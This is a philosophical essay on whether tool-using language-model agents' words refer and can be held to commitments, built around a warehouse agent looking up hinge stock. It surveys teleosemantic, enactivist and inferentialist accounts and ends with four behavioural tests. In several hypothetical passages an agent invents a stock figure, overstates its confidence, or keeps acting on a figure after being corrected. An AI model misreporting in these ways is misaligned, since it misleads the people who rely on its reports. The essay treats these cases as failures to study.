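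The same reasoning applies to tools. If a developer connects a finished model to the stock lookup, the model's states keep whatever content they already had, because a single observation such as "212" plays no part in selecting the states that process it. Suppose instead that developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to repair the warehouse's stock program, and reward it only when the program runs. A state that helps the model because it tracks whether a file is read-only would tend to survive, and so would acquire the function of tracking that. Finding out how much models learn about their environments from such training requires experiments.

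The basis for the reward also matters. If trainers reward a model for reporting the figure that the lookup returns, training doesn't favour a state that tracks the shelf over one that tracks the record, even when the record is out of date. It would favour states that track the shelf only if the reward depended on a count of the hinges.

There may be an exception for tools added after training. Models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this process may select among patterns of activity inside the network. If so, an agent that tries a dozen commands in one session and sees which ones fail might briefly acquire states with new functions. This is the most speculative part of their account, and a single stock query wouldn't be enough to produce such states.

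### Model, harness or loop?

All of this assumes that the content belongs to the model. For agents, Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether it belongs to the model, the whole assembly or the loop, and they suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

The warehouse agent shows why it matters whether content belongs to the model or to the loop. The model's weights are the same whether there are 212 hinges or twelve, so they can't track the current count. The database row tracks it, and so, briefly, does the text the harness gives the model. If content belongs to the model, the model may have states about hinges and about stock levels in general, but it depends on other things to track the stock on this shelf. If content belongs to the loop, the loop's own history counts. A developer who tried several versions of the agent and kept the one that reported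 stock correctly selected that version for tracking stock. In that case, an added tool could add content after all, though only to the loop.

This may make it too easy for a system to have content. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, pointed out that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers, like those that might hold an oven at a set temperature, until their internal states guide them to success. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that such a controller represents something, since they don't think content requires a mind. But then saying that the loop represents hinges would be saying little more than that it does the job its developer chose it for.

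### Did the model borrow its connection to the world?

Cojocariu, writing in May 2026, accepts that training selects a model's internal states but denies that it selects them in the right way. A frog that strikes at the wrong things goes hungry, so the things its states represent also test those states. A model's states, by contrast, have to satisfy human raters, who score its answers by comparing them with their own beliefs. Cojocariu argues that the raters have a connection to the world and the model only borrows it.

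Suppose every judge wrongly believed that Peano taught in Bologna. Fine-tuning would then favour the wrong answer and strengthen states that track the judges' opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that selection never works perfectly, and that fine-tuning still favours states that track the facts if the judges are usually right. That reply seems reasonable for common knowledge, but less so for questions on which judges do little better than chance.

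Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, so it stops firing when the fly is taken away. Fires are among the distant causes of what a model has learned about "fire", but the model's states don't change when a fire goes out. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their language soon adapts to low gravity and the lack of air, while the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air.

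As an argument about reference, this seems to rule out too much. Our thoughts about Napoleon don't change with what he is doing now, but they are still about him. The advice to step outside is dangerously wrong because it is about going outside, just as an old stock record is wrong about what is on the shelf now. The settlers' model lacks current information, which a tool could supply. If it could read a pressure gauge on the outer door, its answers would vary with the conditions outside, as the frog's detector varies with the fly.

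Training with tools weakens the objection about raters too. A program runs or crashes regardless of what anyone believes, so a model that learns from those outcomes doesn't have to rely on a rater's judgment of them. Cojocariu would probably still deny that the model's words refer. Like Harnad, he thinks reference has to start from a creature's own experience, so that adding a camera to an already trained model is too late. He also thinks it matters that a frog can starve, while a model only has to produce suitable language.

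### Does meaning require intentions?

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences don't refer to anything because nobody means anything by them. A string of characters can have many meanings, and they think the speaker's intentions settle which one it has. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else assumes she meant the cricket bat, but what she said was false because she meant the animal. On this view, models have no such intentions, so nothing settles what "bat" means in their output.

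They explain why models are useful by appealing to what they call ersatz meaning. If a model answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers take the word to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant, and they may learn something true. But the readers are only treating the text as if a competent speaker had produced it.

Hattangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions, not conscious ones, and define an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. They argue that models lack even these, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the animal or the cricket bat, and partly because training only teaches the model to predict tokens. The first point is true of the initial vector, but the network then modifies that vector according to the surrounding words, so its later states can differ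 between the two senses. On the second point, they overlook reinforcement learning, in which developers can reward a model for writing a program that works rather than for matching existing text.

Tool calls make implicit intentions harder to rule out. Suppose a sports shop's agent can search the shop's stock and a wildlife encyclopedia. When a customer asks how many bats are left, it searches the stock. Something inside the model has connected "bats" with searching the stock rather than the encyclopedia, which is close to what Hattangadi and Schoubye ask for. The harness runs the query on the shop's database however a reader interprets the text, which counts against an objection they could raise, that the call is only more predicted text, open to any interpretation.

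They also imagine a community whose language has English grammar but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights. Externalists can accept this, since they expect words with different histories to refer to different things even when the speakers are identical inside. But the example does show that a model trained only on text is insensitive to what its words refer to. Training with tools could change that. If "delete" meant what we mean by "copy", a model rewarded for carrying out file requests would have to learn different behaviour, so its weights would differ too.

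Hattangadi and Schoubye reject the photocopier comparison. They argue that a copy of a book has meaning only because the machine preserves what the author meant, and that models don't preserve meaning in this way. Even by their standards, "212" might be meaningful in an agent's answer if the agent copied it unchanged from a record that a storeman typed, whereas a figure that the model made up would not be. So their view, the most sceptical about models, may give tools a larger role in meaning than externalism does.

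### If the words already refer

The objections don't seem strong enough to overturn the case that a model's names and ordinary nouns already refer to things, though that case depends on theories of reference that philosophers still dispute. If it holds, a model that fabricates a stock figure lacks evidence for the figure, but its words still have meaning.

The lookup would give the agent a reason to say 212 instead of 300, but it wouldn't affect whether the agent's word "hinge" refers to hinges. A second query after a recount could give the agent a reason to change its answer. These benefits depend on whether the record is accurate and on what the agent does with it.

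## Why do enactivists say that a feedback loop is not enough?

Suppose the warehouse agent looks up the hinges, reads the storeman's recount and correctly changes its answer from 212 to 200. Enactivists, who understand cognition as part of how living beings keep themselves going, would say that the agent still lacks something, because neither number matters to it. They ask for more than Harnad's robotic test, which a machine could pass without being alive. Most enactivists also think meaning depends on what a system needs now, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière think the content of a state depends on the history that selected it.

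### Why sugar matters to a bacterium

Enactivism began with *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that cognition depends on having a body that can sense and move, in a wider biological and cultural setting. They rejected the idea that a mind builds an inner picture of a world whose features are already fixed. They thought that the way a creature lives determines what there is for it to deal with.

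The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism constantly rebuilds its parts and the membrane around them, and this stops without nutrients. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium and some other chemicals are bad for it, although a chemist could describe them all without using either word. Enactivists call this sense-making. Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, writes that living beings "bring forth significance" as they deal with their environments.

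In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) complain that researchers use "embodied" so loosely that it's unclear what the body is supposed to contribute to cognition. They describe a living body as a system that has to keep producing itself and could fail to. A robot with cameras and wheels doesn't have a body in this sense, because it stays in one piece whether or not it does anything.

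### Perceiving by moving

A second version of enactivism concerns perception. A box takes up more of your field of view as you walk towards it, and moves to the right in it as you turn your head to the left. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, call such regularities sensorimotor contingencies. They argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world that relies on an implicit mastery of how sensations change with movement. The brain doesn't need a complete inner picture of the room, because you can always look again.

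This version is less demanding than the one based on life, since a system could master such regularities without having a metabolism or being able to die. A stock query still falls far short of this standard, because the agent only sends one number and gets another back. But an agent that operates a computer through clicks and screenshots does something similar to looking around. When it scrolls down, the text moves up, and if it forgets what was at the top of the page, it can scroll back. The comparison is loose, because O'Regan and Noë were explaining visual experience, in which sensation changes continuously with movement, whereas screenshots arrive one at a time.

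Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that models trained on images as well as text have a sensorimotor loop, because such a model analyses a static image and doesn't explore. That is true of a model describing a photograph, but an agent that scrolls and clicks until it finds an invoice does explore. They also object that a model has no goal of its own to pursue by exploring. This objection still applies to such agents, but it comes from the version of enactivism based on life.

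### Three conditions for being an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros mean more by "agent" than a model in a loop. They use three conditions that Barandiaran developed earlier with Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its environment (individuality). It must have its own norms, which come from what it needs to keep going (normativity). It must also be the source of its interactions with the environment and adjust them according to those norms (interactional asymmetry).

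The bacterium meets all three, but metabolism isn't the only way to meet them. A person is also a network of habits that lasts only as long as the person keeps acting on them, and someone's identity as a philosopher can set norms for how they write. So the conditions don't automatically exclude software.

Individuality is difficult to apply to the warehouse agent because it is unclear whether the agent is the weights, the harness, the growing text or all of them together. People also build and maintain every part. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that the hardware does not depend on any processing taking place. A developer could stop the agent for a week and restart it where it left off, whereas a swimming bacterium whose metabolism stopped would soon fall apart. An agent that repaired its own harness or earned the money for its server would be closer to sustaining itself, though only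 slightly if its stored weights would survive anyway.

On normativity, part of their evidence is out of date. They write that models can often find errors in their own output when asked, but never notice them unprompted. The agent that left a comma out of a settings file detected its mistake from the crash, without anyone asking it to check. Their stronger argument is that the standard for what counts as a mistake comes from outside the model. Developers chose the loss function or reward that shaped the model, and the crash is bad only because the manager wants a warning when stock runs low. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, apply this argument to newer agents that do tasks such as managing a calendar. They call such systems "purpose-structured", because people with purposes wrote the texts they learned from, but deny that the systems are ever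 purposeful.

Barandiaran and Almendros think language models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. They illustrate the condition with a hospital patient whose nurse takes care of his needs, so that he benefits but isn't the one acting. A model by itself is similarly passive, since a prompt triggers its response. But the model also reads its own output, so a plan it writes down will influence its next steps, and tools extend this influence. If the manager asks why hinges keep running out, the agent might look up last year's orders, notice that one supplier delivers late, and check that supplier's other parts, all steps the manager didn't choose. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such systems go partway beyond merely reacting, but think they still lack norms of their own to guide what they do.

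These enactivists also say that tools define the "bodies" of these systems, putting the word in quotation marks themselves. The stock lookup determines what the agent can detect and the ordering tool determines what it can change, much as senses and limbs do for an animal. But the agent neither grew these tools nor depends on them to exist. Removing the lookup would make the agent less useful but would not injure it. They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and runs his life from notes and photographs. The notes restore some of the agency he lost through amnesia, but a model given a notes file never had any agency to restore.

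Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether some other kind of digital agency might emerge. Even if their conclusion is right and the warehouse agent isn't an autonomous agent, it doesn't follow that its words refer to nothing or that its stock reports can't be false. That would take a further argument linking meaning to agency.

### Learning by testing predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, might provide that link. It holds that a brain constantly predicts its sensations and works to reduce any mismatch, either by revising the prediction or by acting. *Active inference goes to school* gives the example of body temperature, which the brain expects to be about 37°C. If you feel cold, you can put on a coat, which brings the sensation into line with the prediction.

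Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, use this theory to contrast organisms with language models. They argue that training is almost entirely passive, because a model can't choose what to read or ignore. Animals select their own experiences, so they can learn what causes what, not only what tends to occur together. An animal also senses the state of its own body, and so learns what is good or bad for it. Pezzulo and colleagues grant that a large enough dataset might make up for the lack of action, but they suspect that a system confined to human-made data can't get beyond what people already know.

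An agent can carry out the first part of this, at least in software. Suppose the recorded number of hinges drops every Friday evening, when a backup program runs and staff finish entering the week's sales. The agent can't tell from the records alone which event causes the drop. It could copy the database, predict that the backup will delete some rows, run the backup on the copy and compare the row counts before and after. If the counts match, the prediction was wrong and the agent has to look for another cause. The agent chose the test, and the result didn't depend on what anybody had written about backups.

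The agent loses what it learned when the session ends unless it saves a note. But developers now also train agents by reinforcement learning with tools, so "almost entirely passive" describes their training poorly. Pezzulo and colleagues say that software without a body could learn interactively, and imagine a digital sports coach that learns which advice improves its athletes' results. Their argument about learning therefore doesn't exclude tool-using agents.

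The enactivists' point about what matters to an organism is harder to answer, because a lack of food harms an animal but a missing row in a table does nothing to the agent.

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) replied to an earlier paper by Pezzulo and others, arguing that the difference is mostly one of degree. In their view, models already act, since people and other software use their output, but rarely perceive the effects. In 2023, those effects could reach a model's weights only when developers trained a successor, about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues counted web search as a minimal form of the missing feedback and expected developers to add more. Tool loops have since provided much of it, because an agent often sees the result of its action within seconds.

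They also suggest how acting could help a system locate itself. If you received pictures from dozens of security cameras in place of your normal senses, you could find out which person on screen was you by waving a hand. In the same way, an agent that doesn't know whether its ordering tool writes to the live database or a test copy could create a harmless record and see where it appears. This is a good reply to the charge that models are passive, but it doesn't explain how anything could come to matter to them. The agent could get faster feedback about its orders and still have no stake in whether the hinges arrive.

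### Do agents already enact a digital world?

De Santis and Rizzi (2025) argue in *Noosemia* that agents already do what enactivists describe, though in an extremely simple form so far. They call this "digital enaction" and point to agents that divide a goal into subgoals, act through a browser or command line, and adjust their plans to the results. In their view, such an agent constructs its own world of relevance, and its remaining limits are technical and could be overcome by adding sensors and motors.

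*From Text to Life* (2024), which relates language models to artificial life research, is more cautious. It counts an agent as enacted if its representations develop through training on its own interactions, but as only weakly enacted if it learns from examples in the prompt. By this standard, and on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training a model with tools achieves more than adding tools after training.

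De Santis and Rizzi are right that agents pick out what is relevant. An agent looking for an overdue invoice will ignore the advertisements on a supplier's website. But if the manager asks it to find out what the supplier is promoting, the advertisements become relevant and the invoices stop being relevant. What is relevant to the agent depends on its task, whereas sugar is relevant to a bacterium because of how the bacterium is made. De Santis and Rizzi support their case with a passage from *The Embodied Mind*, but that passage places sensing and moving within a wider biological context, which digital enaction leaves out. Their examples make a reasonable case that agents satisfy something like the sensorimotor version, but don't answer the version based on life.

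### Can something be wrong if nothing is at stake for it?

Functionalists would question whether the demand for a living system is justified. They hold that something is a belief or an inference because of the function it performs, whatever it is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros, who reject this view, illustrate it with someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. A language model can make the same inference and tell you to take one without having seen the sky, just as a person can after getting the forecast from an app.

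A functionalist could accept that nothing matters to the warehouse agent and still deny that this affects whether its beliefs are true or false. Having something at stake explains why a creature cares about being right, but it doesn't obviously explain what makes the creature right. A mouse that flees from every shadow may live longer than one that waits to check, even though most shadows aren't hawks. If its alarm means "hawk", the mouse is usually mistaken, but its mistakes help to keep it alive. An alarm can therefore be good for the mouse without being true. Enactivists could reply that accuracy usually helps survival, or that sense-making is more basic than truth. The first reply doesn't show that stakes are what make an alarm false, and the second doesn't explain what makes it true or false.

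A thermostat is a useful test of the functionalist's reply because it has nothing at stake. Suppose one hangs beside a draughty window and reads 16°C while the rest of the room is at 21°C, so it keeps the heating on. The owner would say it's wrong, but the owner also set the standard by installing it to control the room's temperature. Without that purpose, 16°C would be an accurate reading of the air by the window, just as the frog's brain state would accurately register flies-or-bees if it had no function. An enactivist can therefore say that the thermostat's mistake is really a failure to serve its owner.

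The thermostat also has a complete feedback loop, since it senses the temperature, switches the heating and senses the result. Enactivists are right that this isn't enough, because nothing in the loop determines whether the reading is supposed to match the temperature of the room or of the air by the window. It is less clear that only a living system's needs could determine this, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think a history of selection can.

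The warehouse agent can represent far more than a thermostat, but its goals still come from other people. Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov argue in *Semi-Participants* that this matters for meaning. They accept that models can evaluate and improve their own output, but only within objectives that people have fixed. A full participant in a practice can also question the objectives and help change the norms. Even if the agent noticed that the manufacturer had discontinued part 4471 and suggested that the manager stop keeping 50 in reserve, Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov could say that it was still serving the manager's wider aim of running the warehouse well.

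But a temporary worker whom the manager hires to count hinges also has a goal set by someone else, and may have no say in how the warehouse keeps its records. If the worker reports 212 hinges when there are 200, the report is false whether or not the worker cares. The worker is alive and has plenty of other things at stake, as enactivists will point out, but none of those things is needed to explain why the report is false. Whether the count is right depends on how many hinges are on the shelf, even though the manager decided that somebody should count them.

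So the enactivist argument gives good reason to doubt that the agent cares whether it is right, but much less reason to think that it can't be wrong. Stakes might still affect whether it corrects itself. An animal that keeps misjudging its food goes hungry, but an agent that keeps misreporting stock faces no such pressure, so any habit of checking has to come from its training or instructions. Something must also make "in stock" a claim about the shelf rather than the database. If neither the agent's needs nor its training does, the standard might come from the people who use the phrase, who would call the report wrong even if the agent had nothing to lose.

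## Can a model be held to what its tools report?

Inferentialists hold that people give a phrase its meaning by how they reason with it. On this view, "212 hinges are in stock" is a claim about the shelf because of what people infer from it, what they take it to rule out, and what they accept as grounds for it. A speaker who makes the claim commits to it, and anyone may ask the speaker to back it up. The view goes back to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Robert Brandom (1999), in *Articulating Reasons*, develops it into a general theory that starts with reasoning, where most theories of meaning start with reference.

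An agent that can look up stock can cite the result when the manager asks how it knows. It is less obvious that this makes the agent's answer a claim of its own, which it can be right or wrong in making.

### Why a reliable parrot makes no claim

A parrot might be trained to squawk "That's red" at red things as reliably as any person. Brandom argues in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* that it still wouldn't be claiming anything. A thermostat also responds reliably when it turns on the heating as the temperature drops, as does a lump of iron that rusts in some surroundings and not in others. The parrot doesn't grasp how "That's red" bears on other claims. It doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet" or as ruling out "That's green".

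Following Sellars, Brandom thinks that understanding a concept consists in this practical grasp of what follows from what, so nobody can have just one concept. Most of these inferences have little to do with formal logic. If Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, then Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and anyone who doubts this doesn't understand "west" and "east". Similarly, someone who agrees that the hinge bin is empty but expects to take a hinge from it doesn't understand "empty".

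A model trained only on text is in almost the opposite position to the parrot. A current model can explain why a scarlet hinge isn't green, but it can't respond to the hinge itself without a sensor or tool. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Sellars distinguished moves within language, which go from one claim to another, from transitions into and out of it. A language-entry move goes from an observation to a claim, as when you see a red light and think "the light is red". A language-exit move goes from a claim to an action, as when you think "I must stop now" and brake.

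The warehouse agent's loop has a counterpart to each of Sellars's moves and transitions. The agent goes from the observation "on hand: 40" to the claim that there are 40 hinges, then to the conclusion that stock is below the reserve of 50, and then to a call that orders more. But Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are. This matters for the agent because its entry move starts from text, so a sceptic could describe the whole process as more moves within language.

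*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It suggests that text-only models fit "hyper-inferentialism", which leaves perception out of the reasoning that gives words their meaning. Brandom's own "strong" version can include perception, so models that also take in images might fit it. Models that use tools might fit it too, if reading a tool's output is enough like perceiving something.

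### Keeping score in the warehouse

Brandom (2018) writes that making a claim commits you to something, and that your entitlement to that commitment is always open to question. Understanding a claim means knowing what the speaker is committed to, what would entitle them to it, and what is incompatible with it. Each participant in a conversation keeps track of these things for the others, which inferentialists call "scorekeeping".

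Suppose the manager keeps score for the agent after asking about part 4471.

| What the agent has received | What it reports | What the report commits it to | Its entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on hand: 212" | 212 in stock | An order for 150 can go out today | Good, if the records are usually right |
| "on hand: 212", then the storeman's count of 200 | Still 212 | The storeman miscounted, or the stock has changed since | Lost, unless it can explain the difference |
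| "status: ok" and no count | 212 in stock | An order for 150 can go out today | None |
| "status: ok" and no count | None in stock | Not even one hinge can go out | None |
| "status: ok" and no count | The lookup returned no count | This reply leaves the stock level open | Good |

When a lookup returns nothing, the agent may still be able to use an older result. If Monday's lookup returned 212 and today's returns nothing, the agent can say that the record showed 212 on Monday, which is a weaker claim than saying it shows 212 today.

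A scorekeeper also treats false claims differently from unsupported ones. A manager who saw the driver leave with twelve unlogged hinges would reject the agent's report of 212 but not blame the agent for it. If the tool had returned nothing, the manager could fault the agent for reporting any figure, even a correct one.

How strongly the agent states its claim also matters. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's theory to explain what is wrong with overclaiming. A reader who takes an overstated claim as settled will build further conclusions on it, and nobody will hold the speaker to account for those conclusions. An agent could say "The record shows 212" or "I have confirmed that there are exactly 212" after the same lookup. Since its only support is the record, it is entitled only to the first, weaker claim.

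### When is an observation a reason?

John McDowell raised a difficulty about language-entry moves in *Mind and World* (1994). If experience is merely a causal impact on the mind, it can explain why someone has a belief but can't give them a reason to hold it. McDowell compares this to a tornado dropping someone back in a place she is banned from. The tornado excuses her presence without justifying it. But if only other beliefs can justify a belief, it's hard to see how the world constrains what we think. McDowell's solution is that experience already has conceptual content, so you can see that the shelf is empty and reason from that.

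A tool's output seems well suited to serve as a reason, because "on hand: 212" is already in a form that can be used as a premise. But it is a reason only for a reader who understands it, and a critic could object that for the model these characters simply cause the next ones. That objection is incomplete, because the processes in a human brain are causal too. McDowell's more demanding requirement is that thinkers be ready to question whether their apparent reasons are good ones. If the lookup returns "on hand: -3", an agent that reports minus three hinges has merely reacted to the text, while one that concludes the record must be wrong and looks for a delivery that nobody entered has assessed the observation as evidence.

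John Haugeland made a related demand in *Having Thought* (1998), using chess as an example. If you seem to see a rook move diagonally, you have to look again, because rooks don't move that way, and you may find that the piece is a bishop. Haugeland thought that someone who accepted whatever seemed to happen wouldn't be perceiving chess moves. Hinges have rules too, since they don't appear from nowhere. If the record goes from 212 on Monday to 260 on Tuesday, with no deliveries or returns, an agent whose claims are meant to be true of the hinges, and not just of the database, should investigate. Haugeland also thought a thinker must care about such standards, and he complained that computers don't give a damn. This raises the enactivists' point about stakes again, but we can look for the checking itself in an agent's behaviour.

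### Perception or testimony?

When you see that a shelf is empty, your entitlement to believe it depends on your eyesight and the light. When the storeman tells you it's empty, your entitlement depends on him, and you can refer anyone who doubts you to him. The stock lookup is closer to testimony, because a person counted the hinges and typed the number. But the lookup returns only the figure, with no explanation or defense of it, so a serious challenge has to go to the storeman. Nobody asserted the temperature reading from a sensor in the warehouse, and its standing depends on whether the sensor works, as with a gauge that a person reads. When a program crashes after the agent edits it, the error message comes closest to perception, because it reports the result of something the agent just did.

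Some philosophers would say a model can't pass on testimony. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) follow Brandom in treating assertion as an action, and argue that giving and evaluating reasons requires moral agency. If machines aren't moral agents, this limits when their outputs can serve as reasons for belief. The manager could still treat the agent's report as a reading from an instrument with a good record, or use it to find the storeman's entry. So if Sparrow and colleagues are right, the manager can use the report as evidence but can't rely on the agent's word as they would on a colleague's.

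In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that being told something isn't an inferior way to encounter facts, and that our own contact with the world also depends on intermediaries, our sense organs. They consider the objection that we can check what people tell us by looking for ourselves, whereas a model can only be told more. They reply that further testimony can settle doubts about earlier testimony, so having several kinds of source isn't essential.

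This seems right about kinds of source, but it leaves out independence. If the manager doubts the figure of 212 and the agent runs the lookup again, it will read 212 from the same row again. The storeman's recount is also testimony, but it doesn't depend on the row, so it can expose the error. An agent with one database and no way to request a count has plenty of testimony but little chance of finding out that the database is wrong.

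### Do models already follow the norms?

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that the symbol grounding problem doesn't arise for language models. It arises only if meaning is a link between words and things. If meaning instead comes from a community's norms for using words, a model can infer those norms from the patterns they leave in what people write. He adapts Bender and Koller's story of the octopus that can't help an islander fend off a bear. If the octopus had also listened to two other islanders, both experts, who talked only about fighting bears with sticks, he argues, it could give excellent advice without ever encountering a stick.

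Gubelmann predicts that nothing in principle limits what models can do with language, and this prediction has held up well. But other theories can explain the same success, and he leaves open whether models understand meaning. Knowing a norm is also different from being able to comply with it. A text-only model may know that you shouldn't report a stock count unless you have one, but unless someone tells it the count for this shelf, it can comply only by declining to give a figure. With a lookup, it can give the count and have grounds for it. Tools could therefore matter on an inferentialist view even if the words already mean something without them.

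In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) also uses Brandom's theory to defend the possibility of AI participants. He argues that participation depends on whether a system can back up its own claims and ask others to back up theirs, and that the complexity of its neural network doesn't stop it from being a rational agent.

### When does it make sense to speak of belief?

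In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) asks when we should use words such as "belief". He argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. To have beliefs about the world, a system must be able to update them appropriately when it gets evidence from the world. A model connected to a reliable website might come closer, but only the whole system would then be a candidate for having beliefs, because the model inside it is still predicting sequences.

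In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says he did not mean that models are "just" predictors and could never have beliefs, as some readers had thought. He is interested in how people use the word "belief". He finds its original use in situations such as one person asking another whether a pot is full of water, and the other going over, looking in and reporting back. A simple chatbot can't do this. As developers add images, web access, the ability to run code, and eventually a robot's body or an avatar, people gradually need less caution in using the word.

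The warehouse agent is somewhere in the middle. If the manager asks whether the hinge bin is empty, it can check, but only in a record that depends on someone else having looked. An agent that controlled a camera above the bin would be closer to the person with the pot. Shanahan does not specify a point at which a system begins to have beliefs. That is sensible if the question is how to use a word, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether a particular agent's reports respond to evidence.

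Cappelen and Dever reply to Shanahan's requirement. They point out that many people are dogmatic and update badly, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. They also give an example of ChatGPT updating well. The user describes a bag of 1,000 marbles, of which 999 are large and red and one is small and blue. ChatGPT is 99.9% confident that a marble drawn at random is red. When the user adds that the drawn marble is small, ChatGPT's confidence that it is red drops to zero.

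In the example, the model does draw the right conclusion from new information. But the user made up the bag and its contents, so nothing outside the conversation could prove the model or the user wrong. An agent that expects a program to run and then sees it crash is a better example, because neither the agent nor the user decided the result. The point about dogmatic people is fair, but it concerns whether a system has beliefs at all. A manager deciding whether to rely on an agent, or on a dogmatic storeman, needs to know how well they update on new information.

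Cappelen and Dever also suggest that a model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way may be evidence for the model, much as a sentence's sounding grammatical is evidence for you. This is somewhat plausible for the capital of Mongolia, because the inclination was shaped by training on a great deal of human writing. But if the lookup for part 4471 comes back empty and the model is still inclined to write "212", the suggestion is not plausible, because nothing about this shelf shaped that inclination.

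### Does only the deployer answer for the claim?

The main inferentialist objection to this is that models don't take on commitments, however well they reason. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that people do all the scorekeeping when they talk to a language model. They decide whether its output is correct, they bear the consequences of acting on it, and the output has no standing in the conversation until they take it up. Better models don't change this. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* similarly describes model outputs as simulations of assertion, and Hattangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs have any meaning of their own.

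Fenoglio thinks that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice, where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements in ways that leave you worse off. He concludes that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion." Similarly, someone could draft flawless documents for twenty years without becoming a notary, because that takes an appointment. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

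This is persuasive as an account of responsibility. If the agent invents a figure of 212 and the company promises a customer 200 hinges it doesn't have, the company has to put things right. The manager can take away the agent's access to the ordering tool, but the agent loses nothing it cares about. Blaming "the AI" would also be too easy on the people who chose to rely on it.

It's less convincing as an account of correctness. The agent's report, like the temporary worker's count, can be false even though other people set the standard for it. An agent's output can also take effect before anyone reads it. For example, a supplier's automated system could process an agent's order and have the goods loaded onto a lorry before anybody sees the order. Fenoglio could reply that the order has normative standing only because people set up these systems and will eventually assess the result. But we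 could still ask whether the agent's reports respond to evidence, as we could with the worker's.

Laurier (2009) argues in *Making "Reasons" Explicit* that it's doubtful whether commitment, the central notion in Brandom's theory, is really normative. If it isn't, an agent that keeps its claims consistent with the evidence may differ less from a speaker who undertakes commitments than Fenoglio supposes.

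### Four tests

The scorekeeping example suggests how an agent would behave if it had commitments, whatever we call them. Researchers can test for this behavior by changing what the harness returns and observing what the agent says and does.

1. The claim follows the observation. If the lookup returns 87 where it would have returned 212, the agent should report 87, and should also stop saying that an order for 150 can go out. This tests the language-entry move and some of the inferences that depend on it.
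2. The agent withdraws the claim when the observation fails. After "status: ok" with no count, it should say that it has no current figure. If the storeman explains that Monday's figure belonged to a different part, it should drop that figure too. This tests whether it keeps track of entitlement.
3. Contrary evidence changes later action. If a recount finds 40 hinges, the agent should warn the manager and hold back the order for 150. Thanking the storeman for the correction and then shipping on the old figure would be a failure, since claims are supposed to guide language-exit moves as well as further talk.
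4. Stated confidence tracks success. Claims that the agent makes more confidently should turn out true more often, as calibration measures and AUROC can show in different ways. This tests whether the strength of its commitments matches its grounds for them.

The parrot can roughly track what it observes, at least for red things, and a thermostat's behaviour changes with the temperature. A programmer could even write a short script that passed all four tests for part 4471. It would print the count, print "no count" if the field was empty, hold back orders when stock was low, and assign lower confidence to older records. No inferentialist should conclude that the script understands "hinge", because it can do nothing else with the word. The tests are informative only if researchers run them on a wide range of claims and on failures that nobody has written a rule for, such as a count that is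 plausible on its own but conflicts with last week's sales.

Passing might also show something weaker than belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, or treating it as good enough to act on. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. For example, the manager might believe there are 212 hinges but assume only 180 when making promises to an important customer. An agent could likewise act on a figure in one task without relying on it in another. To distinguish belief from acceptance, researchers would have to repeat the tests with the same evidence but different stakes.

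### Who would accept a pass?

Cappelen and Dever would consider passing more than enough. They take it as an observed fact that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and they call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system has no mind, so failing wouldn't change their view. Gubelmann could explain what the agent's words mean without the tests, but the tests would show whether it can apply the norms it has picked up. Marchettoni seems the most likely to accept a broad pass as enough for taking part in reasoning, if the agent could also defend its claims and challenge other people's.

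Shanahan would probably say that passing the test made "belief" a more natural word for the whole system, with fewer caveats. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They think models have the representations but find the evidence on action inconclusive. Showing that tool reports change an agent's later actions would help to fill that gap, especially if the agent pursued the same goal through different kinds of setback.

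McDowell and Haugeland would want more than a pass on these tests, because an agent could withdraw every unsupported claim in them and still never question a result that looked normal. Haugeland would add that the agent doesn't care whether its standards hold. Neither Fenoglio nor Sparrow and colleagues would accept any pass as enough, because passing a test of behaviour can't make the agent a responsible party.

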